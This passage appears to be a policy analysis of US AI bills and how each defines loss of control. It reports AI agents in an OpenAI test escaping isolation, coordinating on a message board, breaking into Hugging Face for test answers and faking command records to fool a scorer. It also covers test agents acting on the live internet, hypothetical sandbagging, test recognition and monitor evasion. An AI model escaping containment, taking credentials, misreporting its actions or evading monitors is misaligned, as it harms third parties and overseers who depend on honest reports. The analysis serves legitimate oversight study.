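The bill separately lists "evading control" as one of the three routes to a catastrophic risk. It counts only if the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Property includes intangible property, which could cover data, but not a fall in a company's share price. The bill also excludes risks from information already public in similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

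The bill defines catastrophic risk by what is foreseeable, so officials could find one before anyone was hurt. A catastrophic risk that is "present or impending" is an imminent catastrophic risk, which is the condition for an emergency order. If a model escaped without causing harm, its developer would probably have to report it, but the government could not stop the model because of the escape unless it indicated something far worse.

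The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also listed loss of control without defining it. It had no deception clause, and it had "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" in place of the July bill's harm from a materialized risk. That wording would have covered most escapes, but it could also have covered every case in which a user persuaded a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The June draft defined catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the July bill, except that it left cyber weapons out of the weapons route and required the harm to result from the model's actions, whereas the July bill requires only that the model materially contribute to the harm.

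### The Lieu–Moran definition

Lieu and Moran announced their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on July 23, the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident." There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
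- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a loss-of-control scenario requires a system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context, altering operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Much of this resembles the Risk Evaluation Act, but Lieu and Moran limited disobedience to high-stakes contexts and left out the clause on operating beyond the intended scope. A chatbot that only answered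 harmless questions outside its intended scope would therefore not trigger their bill.

The bill counts only what happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense for most tests, because developers deliberately try to make their models misbehave, and a company that had to report every time it succeeded would have a reason to test less. The exclusion is much harder to apply when a model escapes the test environment.

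### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. It did not know whose model was responsible, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

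Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had reduced the models' usual safeguards and run them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the test's solutions.

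In August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had never planned to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately had improvised a message board, shared what they found and divided up the work. Similar behavior had begun in May, when agents in training runs left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the events had not affected its customers' data or its products.

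METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behavior separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

None of the bills was in force. The table shows how each would have applied if it had been, assuming the research model was above the compute thresholds. OpenAI has said only that this model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the incident.

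| Provision | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk Evaluation Act** | | |
| Contrary to instructions | Yes | The task was to exploit assigned software, not another company's servers |
| Deviates from rules | Yes | The agents used internet access and channels that OpenAI had disallowed |
| Alters rules or constraints | Unclear | The agents got around restrictions, which may not be the same as altering them |
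| Beyond intended scope | Yes | One agent's own reasoning called the attack "potentially outside intended scope" |
| Unintended goals | Unclear | The agents wanted test answers, but some drifted from their tasks |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | Probably, for oversight | Some agents faked records of their actions; neither company reported resistance to shutdown |
| Unpredictable and harmful to humanity | No | The reported harm was limited to a few companies' systems |
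| Scheming behavior | Yes, in rare cases | Investigators found a few attempts to mislead people |
| Adverse AI incident | Yes | Any loss-of-control scenario counts |
| Artificial superintelligence | Not shown | The agents worked autonomously for days, but that does not establish human-level ability across most domains |
| **June 2026 draft** | | |
| Failure of risk-mitigation measures | Probably | OpenAI's isolation of the models failed |
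| **June draft and FRONTIER Act** | | |
| Unauthorized access to weights | Not reported | Neither company described any |
| Loss of control | Probably | The ordinary meaning fits, but neither text defines the term |
| **FRONTIER Act** | | |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | Neither company reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion |
| Deception of the developer | Unclear | The agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer |
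| Catastrophic risk by evading control | Unclear | The agents evaded control, but officials would also have to show that far greater harm was foreseeable |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | | |
| Sabotage of a shutdown | Not reported | Neither company described any |
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Not shown | Neither company reported deaths or gave a cost |
| Concealment from monitoring | Unclear | Faked records might count, unless the testing exclusion applies |
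| Loss-of-control scenario | Unclear | The answer depends on the agents' goals and on the testing exclusion |

### The disputed clauses

The agents' goals are hard to classify. In July, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which suggests they were pursuing the assigned goal by forbidden means. In August, it reported actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and said that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. The August description fits the bills' clauses on goals much better than the July one.

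The answer also depends on how one describes OpenAI's intent. The agents shared its goal if it wanted correct answers, but not if it wanted to see whether they could break into a particular piece of software, because they copied the answers from someone else's server. The distinction hardly matters under the Risk Evaluation Act, because the agents' behavior already met three other clauses. Under the Kill Switch Act, it could determine whether there was a loss-of-control scenario.

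The evidence on deception is also mixed. According to Greenblatt, agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate. Some learned to make the record show one command while they ran another, though the examples investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. The agents were mainly trying to get past an automated scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." The definition of scheming behavior sets no minimum frequency, so rare cases are enough to meet it.

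The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower because it requires deception that is directed against the developer and subverts its controls or monitoring. OpenAI ran the scorer, so deceiving the scorer may count as deceiving OpenAI, but a program that grades a test is not obviously a control. The exception for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff.

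The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had "lost control" of its models in the July incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* likewise reads the FRONTIER Act's definition of loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. OpenAI was more careful in its August account, which called the incident a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents" and referred to a level of capability that "could allow for real loss of control." Its lawyers could use that language to argue that the July events fell short of loss of control. They could add that the company was able to stop the test runs and began doing so once an alert led it to investigate.

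That argument is weak. From July 8 to July 19, agents used internet access that OpenAI had forbidden, and the company did not stop them. Being able to stop a model is of little use to a developer that does not know it needs to. The bill also does not require the loss of control to be permanent.

The Kill Switch Act excludes "structured testing," so it may not cover the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Yet Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reported that the sponsors' announcement cited the breach as an example of the risks their bill addresses. The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters could hardly have checked the exclusion against this case.

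Lieu and Moran could reasonably reply that the exclusion does not cover the break-in, because their definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But they do not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the evaluation was still running when the agents broke in. The exclusion might not cover the unauthorized internet access in May, because that happened during training. The definition would then cover this earlier, less serious conduct but not the break-in. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the exclusion to conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

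The bill covers a company only if it offers an AI system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. OpenAI would presumably qualify through its commercial products. It is less clear whether a company that qualifies because of one model must also report incidents involving another model that it does not offer to third parties.

### A formatting mistake and a hidden ability

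If a company tells its chatbot to answer in bullet points and it replies in paragraphs, the chatbot has behaved contrary to an operator's instruction. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, this is a loss-of-control scenario and an adverse AI incident. If the instruction came from a customer, the result would depend on whether a customer is an "operator," a word the act does not define. The FRONTIER Act would not apply on any sensible reading.

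The Kill Switch Act would not cover the slip either, because the chatbot has no unintended goal and little is at stake. The bill might apply if the chatbot were used in a power plant's control room and operators relied on the format to read safety data. A simple slip there would still involve no unintended goal, though, so the bill would probably not cover it unless it was bad enough to meet the threshold for deaths or economic damage.

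A model that hides an ability is much more worrying, even if nothing has escaped and nobody has been hurt. For example, a developer might test whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model has the knowledge but deliberately gives poor answers, the developer could conclude that it is safe to release.

The Risk Evaluation Act covers this case. The model deceived its designers by hiding a capability, which counts as scheming behavior under the act. The act mentions hiding "capabilities and objectives" only as an example of deception, so the model need not have hidden an objective as well.

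The FRONTIER Act's exception for evaluations meant to elicit deception should not apply here, because the developer designed this test to measure knowledge of biology. The hidden ability concerns weapons, which helps show an increased catastrophic risk. The deception clause would then apply if the test is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring," which it probably is if the developer uses the score to decide on release. If the developer had set up the test to see whether the model would sandbag, the exception would apply and the deception clause would not require a report.

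The Kill Switch Act's concealment clause mentions hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, which closely matches what the model did. But the model did this during structured testing, which the bill excludes, even though testing is when hiding a capability would benefit a model most.

### Is the broad definition too vague?

The Risk Evaluation Act's definition is open to legal and practical objections. Courts can strike down a law under the Constitution's guarantee of due process if it is so unclear that people cannot tell what it prohibits. Terms such as "intended scope" and "unpredictable manner" give developers little guidance, particularly for a general-purpose model that people use in ways nobody planned. In practice, almost every AI system deviates from an instruction now and then. If the Energy Department counted each deviation, every model would be nearly certain to have an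 adverse incident, and nobody could tell from the results whether a model had ignored formatting instructions or broken into servers.

The legal objection is weak against the bill as written, because the bill does not forbid loss of control. It would fine developers that refuse to take part in testing, withhold materials the department asks for, or release a model without having complied. A company can tell whether it has handed over its model's weights, even if the meaning of "unpredictable" is unclear. Courts also tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law.

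A broad definition is useful in a research program. The events leading to the July break-in began in May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The note did no damage, so a definition based on casualties or costs would not have covered it, but the clause on deviating from rules does. Someone tracking such deviations might have noticed that they were becoming more serious.

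The practical objection still has force. The department could sort incidents by severity when it designed its tests, but the act does not require it to. Nor could the department narrow the definition, because the Secretary of Energy's power to propose a new definition covers only the term "advanced artificial intelligence system." The legal objection would become much stronger if Congress later reused the seven clauses to impose liability or ban releases. That is a real possibility, since the act directs the department to recommend permanent standards and licensing rules based on its test results. For those purposes, the clauses on altering constraints and subverting oversight would be a better starting point than the ones on instructions and scope.

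### Could the government enforce an undefined term?

The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident once it had facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred, and would face civil penalties if it failed to. Without a definition, the developer would make the first decision about what to report, and it would have obvious reasons to read the term narrowly.

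The OpenAI case shows how that reading could change when a company must report. A team at the company noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access in late May. If unauthorized internet access is a loss of control, OpenAI would have owed the government a report about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the term means something more drastic, the duty might not have arisen until July 20, when the company linked its agents to an intrusion that Hugging Face had already made public. A court would probably hesitate to fine a company for choosing the later date if the law did not specify the earlier one. *Congress moves at tech pace* favors the broad reading and calls for the sponsors to write it into the bill.

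One defense of the sponsors' choice is that the ordinary meaning is clear enough for serious cases. Few people would deny that a developer has lost control of a model that is breaking into another company's servers without the developer's knowledge. Detailed definitions also go out of date, and companies can work around them. Lieu and Moran wrote a more careful definition than the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did, but within days it was unclear whether that definition covered the most prominent example of the problem. Developers would not be the only ones to judge what qualifies, because members of the public could also submit incident reports. Hugging Face or its staff could presumably have filed one under this provision. Because each report must explain why an incident qualifies, officials and companies could develop a shared understanding of the term over time.

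A second defense is that an agency could define the term. Regulators often define technical terms and can revise them faster than Congress can pass a new law. But the FRONTIER Act does not expressly authorize the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to define loss of control. The closest provision lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Those frameworks must cover how developers identify critical safety incidents, so the Under Secretary could use the requirements to describe loss of control. However, the requirements would not bind smaller frontier developers, which also have to report incidents.

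The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and security incidents the bill covers. The bill directs the agency to update the definitions of covered companies and technology, but not of covered incidents or loss-of-control scenarios.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, so an express instruction to define loss of control matters more than it once did. Congress can still authorize an agency to define a particular term. If the Under Secretary defined loss of control without that authority, a developer could ask a court to adopt a narrower definition. Elsewhere, the bill grants such authority by requiring the Under Secretary to issue, within 180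 days of enactment, criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. The sponsors could add loss of control to the same instruction.

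## Mandatory federal testing before release

The Risk Evaluation Act would apply its broad definition of loss of control in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them. The department would report its findings to Congress and to the developers, who would not have to act on them.

### The program from start to finish

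The bill Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a model above the compute threshold would have to participate and, on request, provide whatever the program needed, including the model's code, training data, weights, and details of its design and training. This duty could begin long before the model was finished, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer.

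The department would then run standardized, classified tests to collect data on how likely each model is to cause an adverse AI incident, such as loss of control or scheming. Red teams with the skills of sophisticated attackers would try to jailbreak the models, or get them to ignore their safety training. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by outside experts and "blind model evaluations," a term the act does not define.

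These instructions are fairly specific about misuse, such as people jailbreaking a model, but vague about loss of control. The act names no method for testing whether a model would resist shutdown or copy itself without being attacked.

The department would give each participating developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures it had evaluated. Within 360 days of enactment, it would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. The plan would have to cover test results on self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, as well as weapons. It would also recommend standards and licensing rules, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. The department would update the plan every year. The program would end seven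 years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

The sponsors presented the testing program as fact-finding. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley said that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported," and Blumenthal wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither senator's statement mentioned loss of control. Both promised that the public would learn more about the risks, but the tests would be classified, and the act would require reports only to developers and Congress.

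### Release without a pass mark

The act would let a developer deploy an advanced system only if it was participating in the program and supplying what the Secretary requested, and it sets no other condition. If the department's testers found that a model tried to copy itself out of the laboratory in half of their trials, they would include this in their report, but the developer could still lawfully release the model the next day. Under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, reviewers could have stopped a release, but the bill's sponsors had left loss of control off their list of risks.

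It is also unclear when a developer would have participated enough. The act sets no deadline for the department to test a model and does not require the developer to wait for results. A company that had enrolled and answered every request could argue that it was free to release its model before testing was finished. During the first 90 days, developers would already be required to participate in a program that might not yet exist.

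To "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer." A company that used a new model only for its own research would not be deploying it. There is some doubt about whether the definition covers even ordinary commercial services, in which customers use a model over the internet, because the model stays on the developer's own servers and therefore in its custody. The sponsors presumably meant to cover such services, and a court would probably agree, because the deployment ban would otherwise not apply to most of the leading American models.

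Keeping a model in-house would not necessarily excuse its developer from testing. The duty to participate covers anyone who builds an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce," whether or not they release it. Whether that duty covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in would have been unclear. OpenAI could have argued that the model was not for use in commerce, and the government could have replied that a company's internal research serves its business. Either way, the ban on deployment would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents got out during a test.

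### A minimum fine with no maximum

A developer that refused to participate, withheld materials or released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The act sets no maximum and gives no guidance on when a fine should exceed the minimum.

It is doubtful that the minimum fine of $1 million a day would hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged it high enough to do so. The FRONTIER Act's revenue tiers give a sense of scale. A developer with $50 million in revenue over three years would owe that entire sum after 50 days, but one with $5 billion would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to owe its three-year revenue. A company that rich might willingly pay $90 million to release a profitable model three months before a rival. A court could impose more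 than the minimum, although the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would limit the amount.

Counting the days of violation could be difficult when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The act defines deployment as an action, and publishing takes less than a day, so the developer could argue that its unlawful deployment lasted one day, even though nobody could recall the copies. The government would do better to charge the developer with failing to participate in the program, since that violation would continue until the developer joined.

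### Containment, superintelligence and nationalization

The program would also develop "recommended containment protocols," contingency plans, and ways to reduce the risks its tests revealed. Developers could ignore the recommendations, but some would probably want them. A detailed account of how other companies' models had tried to escape might have helped OpenAI's engineers before the July break-in. If that account was classified, the department would first have to find a way to share it with people without security clearances.

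Under the act, the department would help Congress judge whether AI systems now under control could become superintelligent, exceed human oversight or threaten humanity's existence. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise," which could include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Nationalization would mean government ownership of AI companies or their models.

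This clause of the Risk Evaluation Act would require only proposals, and the Act would give the Energy Department no authority to seize anything. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, so Congress would have to pass another law before any seizure. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners.

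Biometric Update called the clause perhaps the bill's most controversial and reported that Hawley and Blumenthal see planning for extreme scenarios as one of its merits. If a superintelligent system were months away, Congress would have little time to decide who should control it, and with a plan written in advance, members would at least know their choices. But a government laboratory could lose control of such a system just as a company could, so the department would need to show that nationalization would improve containment or slow development. The clause might also make companies less forthcoming, because the officials asking for their weights and training methods would be the same ones studying whether to take them over.

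### Senator Blackburn's version and its critics

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the program in a much larger discussion draft. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes an Energy Department evaluation program of the same name, with mandatory participation, a duty to supply information and a ban on deployment until the developer complies. An outline her office released in December 2025 had already included the program. The March summary doesn't mention a daily fine or a seven-year limit.

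In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, one supporter praised the plan to collect data on loss-of-control scenarios and saw an urgent need to strengthen the Energy Department's ability to test the most advanced systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) agreed that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models but objected to almost everything about the draft's approach. It found that the draft kept the 90-day deadline, the demand for model weights and the study of nationalization, and provided no money. The draft would also write the Commerce Department's existing testing center into law, so two departments would evaluate the same companies' models.

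Lack of money is also a problem in the Senate bill, as Coyle (2025) pointed out in *Review*. Red teams that can match sophisticated attackers are expensive, and so is the computing they would need. The department has some of what the program requires, since it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience with classified research. But without new funds, it would have to take staff and computing time from other work.

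The Foundation for American Innovation's most serious objection was that giving the government a copy of a model's weights creates another place to steal them from. The weights can represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive. The think tank cited 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014, Russia's access to the department's business networks in the 2020 SolarWinds breach, and a July 2025 breach of a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. These examples show that foreign hackers can get into the department's systems, but not how well it protects its classified networks, where it would presumably keep the weights. The act does not require it to keep them there. The sponsors could meet much of the objection by adding that requirement or by letting officials test models on the developer's premises.

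Coyle raised a related concern that nothing in the bill limits the department's power to share what developers give it, including in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. That law already exempts trade secrets and classified material, so a member of the public could not get a model's weights just by requesting them. Sharing with other agencies is a more realistic worry. Coyle also expected the program to turn into regulation, since a compulsory duty backed by fines is already most of a regulatory system. Hawley and Blumenthal would probably agree, since they ask the department to recommend licensing rules.

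### Can a test measure the likelihood of loss of control?

The program's central task is to collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents "for a given advanced AI system." Testers can count how often a model misbehaves in trials, but using that count to estimate the likelihood of real-world incidents is much harder, even if the model is perfectly honest.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that *n* tests reveal no misbehavior at all is

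(1 − p)^n

If a model passes all *n* tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that passes 1,000 tests could therefore fail up to about 3 times in 1,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could misbehave about 3,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million tests that closely resemble real use.

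In a July 2026 test, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked AI agents to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 separate instances. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 created an account on the software-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project, as part of an attempt to attack the target through software it relies on (a supply-chain attack). The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

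Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, sampling error alone would put the underlying rate anywhere from roughly 4% to 15%. The rate also depended on the test setup. OpenAI explained that the institute had switched off safeguards against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them explicitly what they could and could not do online. The institute said this omission was a possible cause. An explicit instruction might have lowered the rate considerably, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that these models would attack strangers in ordinary use. It was also unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real.

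The British result was still useful. It showed that two leading models would sometimes go beyond the limits their testers intended, and statistical objections don't change that. It also showed that government testers can lose control of a model. The Energy Department would take that risk every time it tested a model's ability to escape.

A further difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2024, during a retrieval exercise, Claude 3 Opus guessed that someone had planted an odd sentence "to test if I was paying attention." *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real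 one, so guessing would score 0.5. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that covers the tests companies currently use, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. Most tests for loss of control involve agents, so the ability to spot tests is most damaging there.

*EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that models also behave differently when they recognize one. They trained models against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of test situations. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and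 the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its situation is real.

OpenAI gave a similar warning in September 2026 about its own tests, which rated GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision six days after publication, cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should also consider OpenAI's findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI also reported that models of Astra's class could evade the programs that monitor their written reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to try.

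Access to a model's weights would give the Energy Department an advantage over most outside testers. Its researchers could examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognized a test, as some of the work that *EvalDetectBench* reviews has done, and could try to suppress that recognition. This is the best technical argument for the act's demand for weights, though supporters would have to balance it against the risk that the weights would be stolen. Even with the weights, the department could report how often a model misbehaved under stated conditions and whether new models did so more often than old ones, but it could not honestly give Congress a single probability that a model would escape.

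According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has urged lawmakers to combine testing before release with reports of what goes wrong afterward, because the tests will miss things. The Risk Evaluation Act does not give developers a standing duty to report incidents. Its annual updates to Congress would draw on the program's own tests, and a developer that discovered an escape after release would have to tell the department only if the department asked.

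### Voluntary testing by the government

While Congress considered compulsory tests, federal agencies were already testing frontier models by agreement. The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that in May 2026 CAISI agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would be run in classified environments. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons,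 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

President Trump added a second system in June with Executive Order 14409, which created a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticized this arrangement because no outsider can catch the agency's mistakes. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the models that meet the standard before they go to the first trusted customers.

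Developers can refuse the government review of new models that President Trump's AI safety order seeks. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no government veto over release.

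| | Risk Evaluation Act | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Pending bill | In effect | In effect |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Main subject | Adverse incidents, including loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Hacking ability |
| Release without taking part | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Release after a bad result | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
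| Fine for refusing | At least $1 million a day | None | None |

Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration finished designing its hacking tests by August 3, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. These tests are somewhat relevant to loss of control, since OpenAI's agents needed hacking skill to reach Hugging Face. But they don't measure whether a model would use that skill against its developer's orders. A highly capable model that always followed its instructions would look more dangerous on such a test than a weaker one that often broke them.

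Outsiders know little else about the tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had not published its framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing. That description may be fair if companies feel unable to refuse a request from the national security agencies. But the order gives those agencies no legal power to block a release, and the Risk Evaluation Act would not give them that power either if the developer had cooperated.

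Hawley welcomed the voluntary tests. "I think the administration is doing some of this informally," he told Roll Call in September, adding that he wanted to "firm it up" so that testing would continue. A statute would be harder to abandon than an executive order, which the next president could revoke as Trump revoked Biden's. The act would also broaden the tests to include scheming and resistance to oversight as well as dangerous skills.

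The administration moved slightly in that direction on September 29, when Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways." Trump said he was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

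## Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to write and publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents to the government. Private organizations, rather than federal testers, would audit the largest developers. Obernolte and Trahan proposed this arrangement in a June 2026 draft and changed it considerably before introducing the bill in July. Trahan revised it again in November. By then, three other House members were preparing a stricter bill.

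### From the June draft to the July bill

The Future of Privacy Forum showed that most of the June draft's safety duties came from recent state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would require developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Its main addition was the independent verification organization, or verifier, a federally licensed private body that would judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thought Congress should not pass it unchanged.

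| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Trained a frontier model and has revenue above $50 million | Trained a frontier model; no revenue test |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| "Very large" developer | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
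| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who checks that a developer follows its framework | A licensed verifier, every six months | An independent auditor, every year |
| Who checks that its safety measures are adequate | A licensed verifier, for all large developers | A licensed verifier, for very large developers only |
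| Protection for whistleblowers | For reporting violations of federal AI law | None |
| Maximum fine for failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation per day | The same |

The 72-hour deadline matches those in New York and Illinois. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, whom Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill, praised the revision for "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added." But some changes loosened the rules. A developer earning $1 billion a year would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft but would need only a compliance auditor under the July bill.

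The sponsors also dropped the section on whistleblowers. Bullock had already found it too weak because it covered only people who reported violations of federal law, and a company can do dangerous things legally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could still report an incident through the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public, but nothing in the bill would prohibit the company from firing them for it. This is a serious omission for loss of control, since a few engineers may be the only people who know that a model has escaped.

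The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to run the system. The July bill assigns the work to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and specifies no amount. It provides only for fees to pay for a register of large developers.

### Three tiers of developer

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, every developer that has trained or started to train a frontier model would have two main duties: reporting critical safety incidents and publishing a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The transparency report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. The bill would prohibit developers from knowingly making false statements in the report.

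Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the government and file an annual statement of their ownership. Very large developers would have to do all of this and retain a verifier. The thresholds include the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, and a company's tier can change from month to month.

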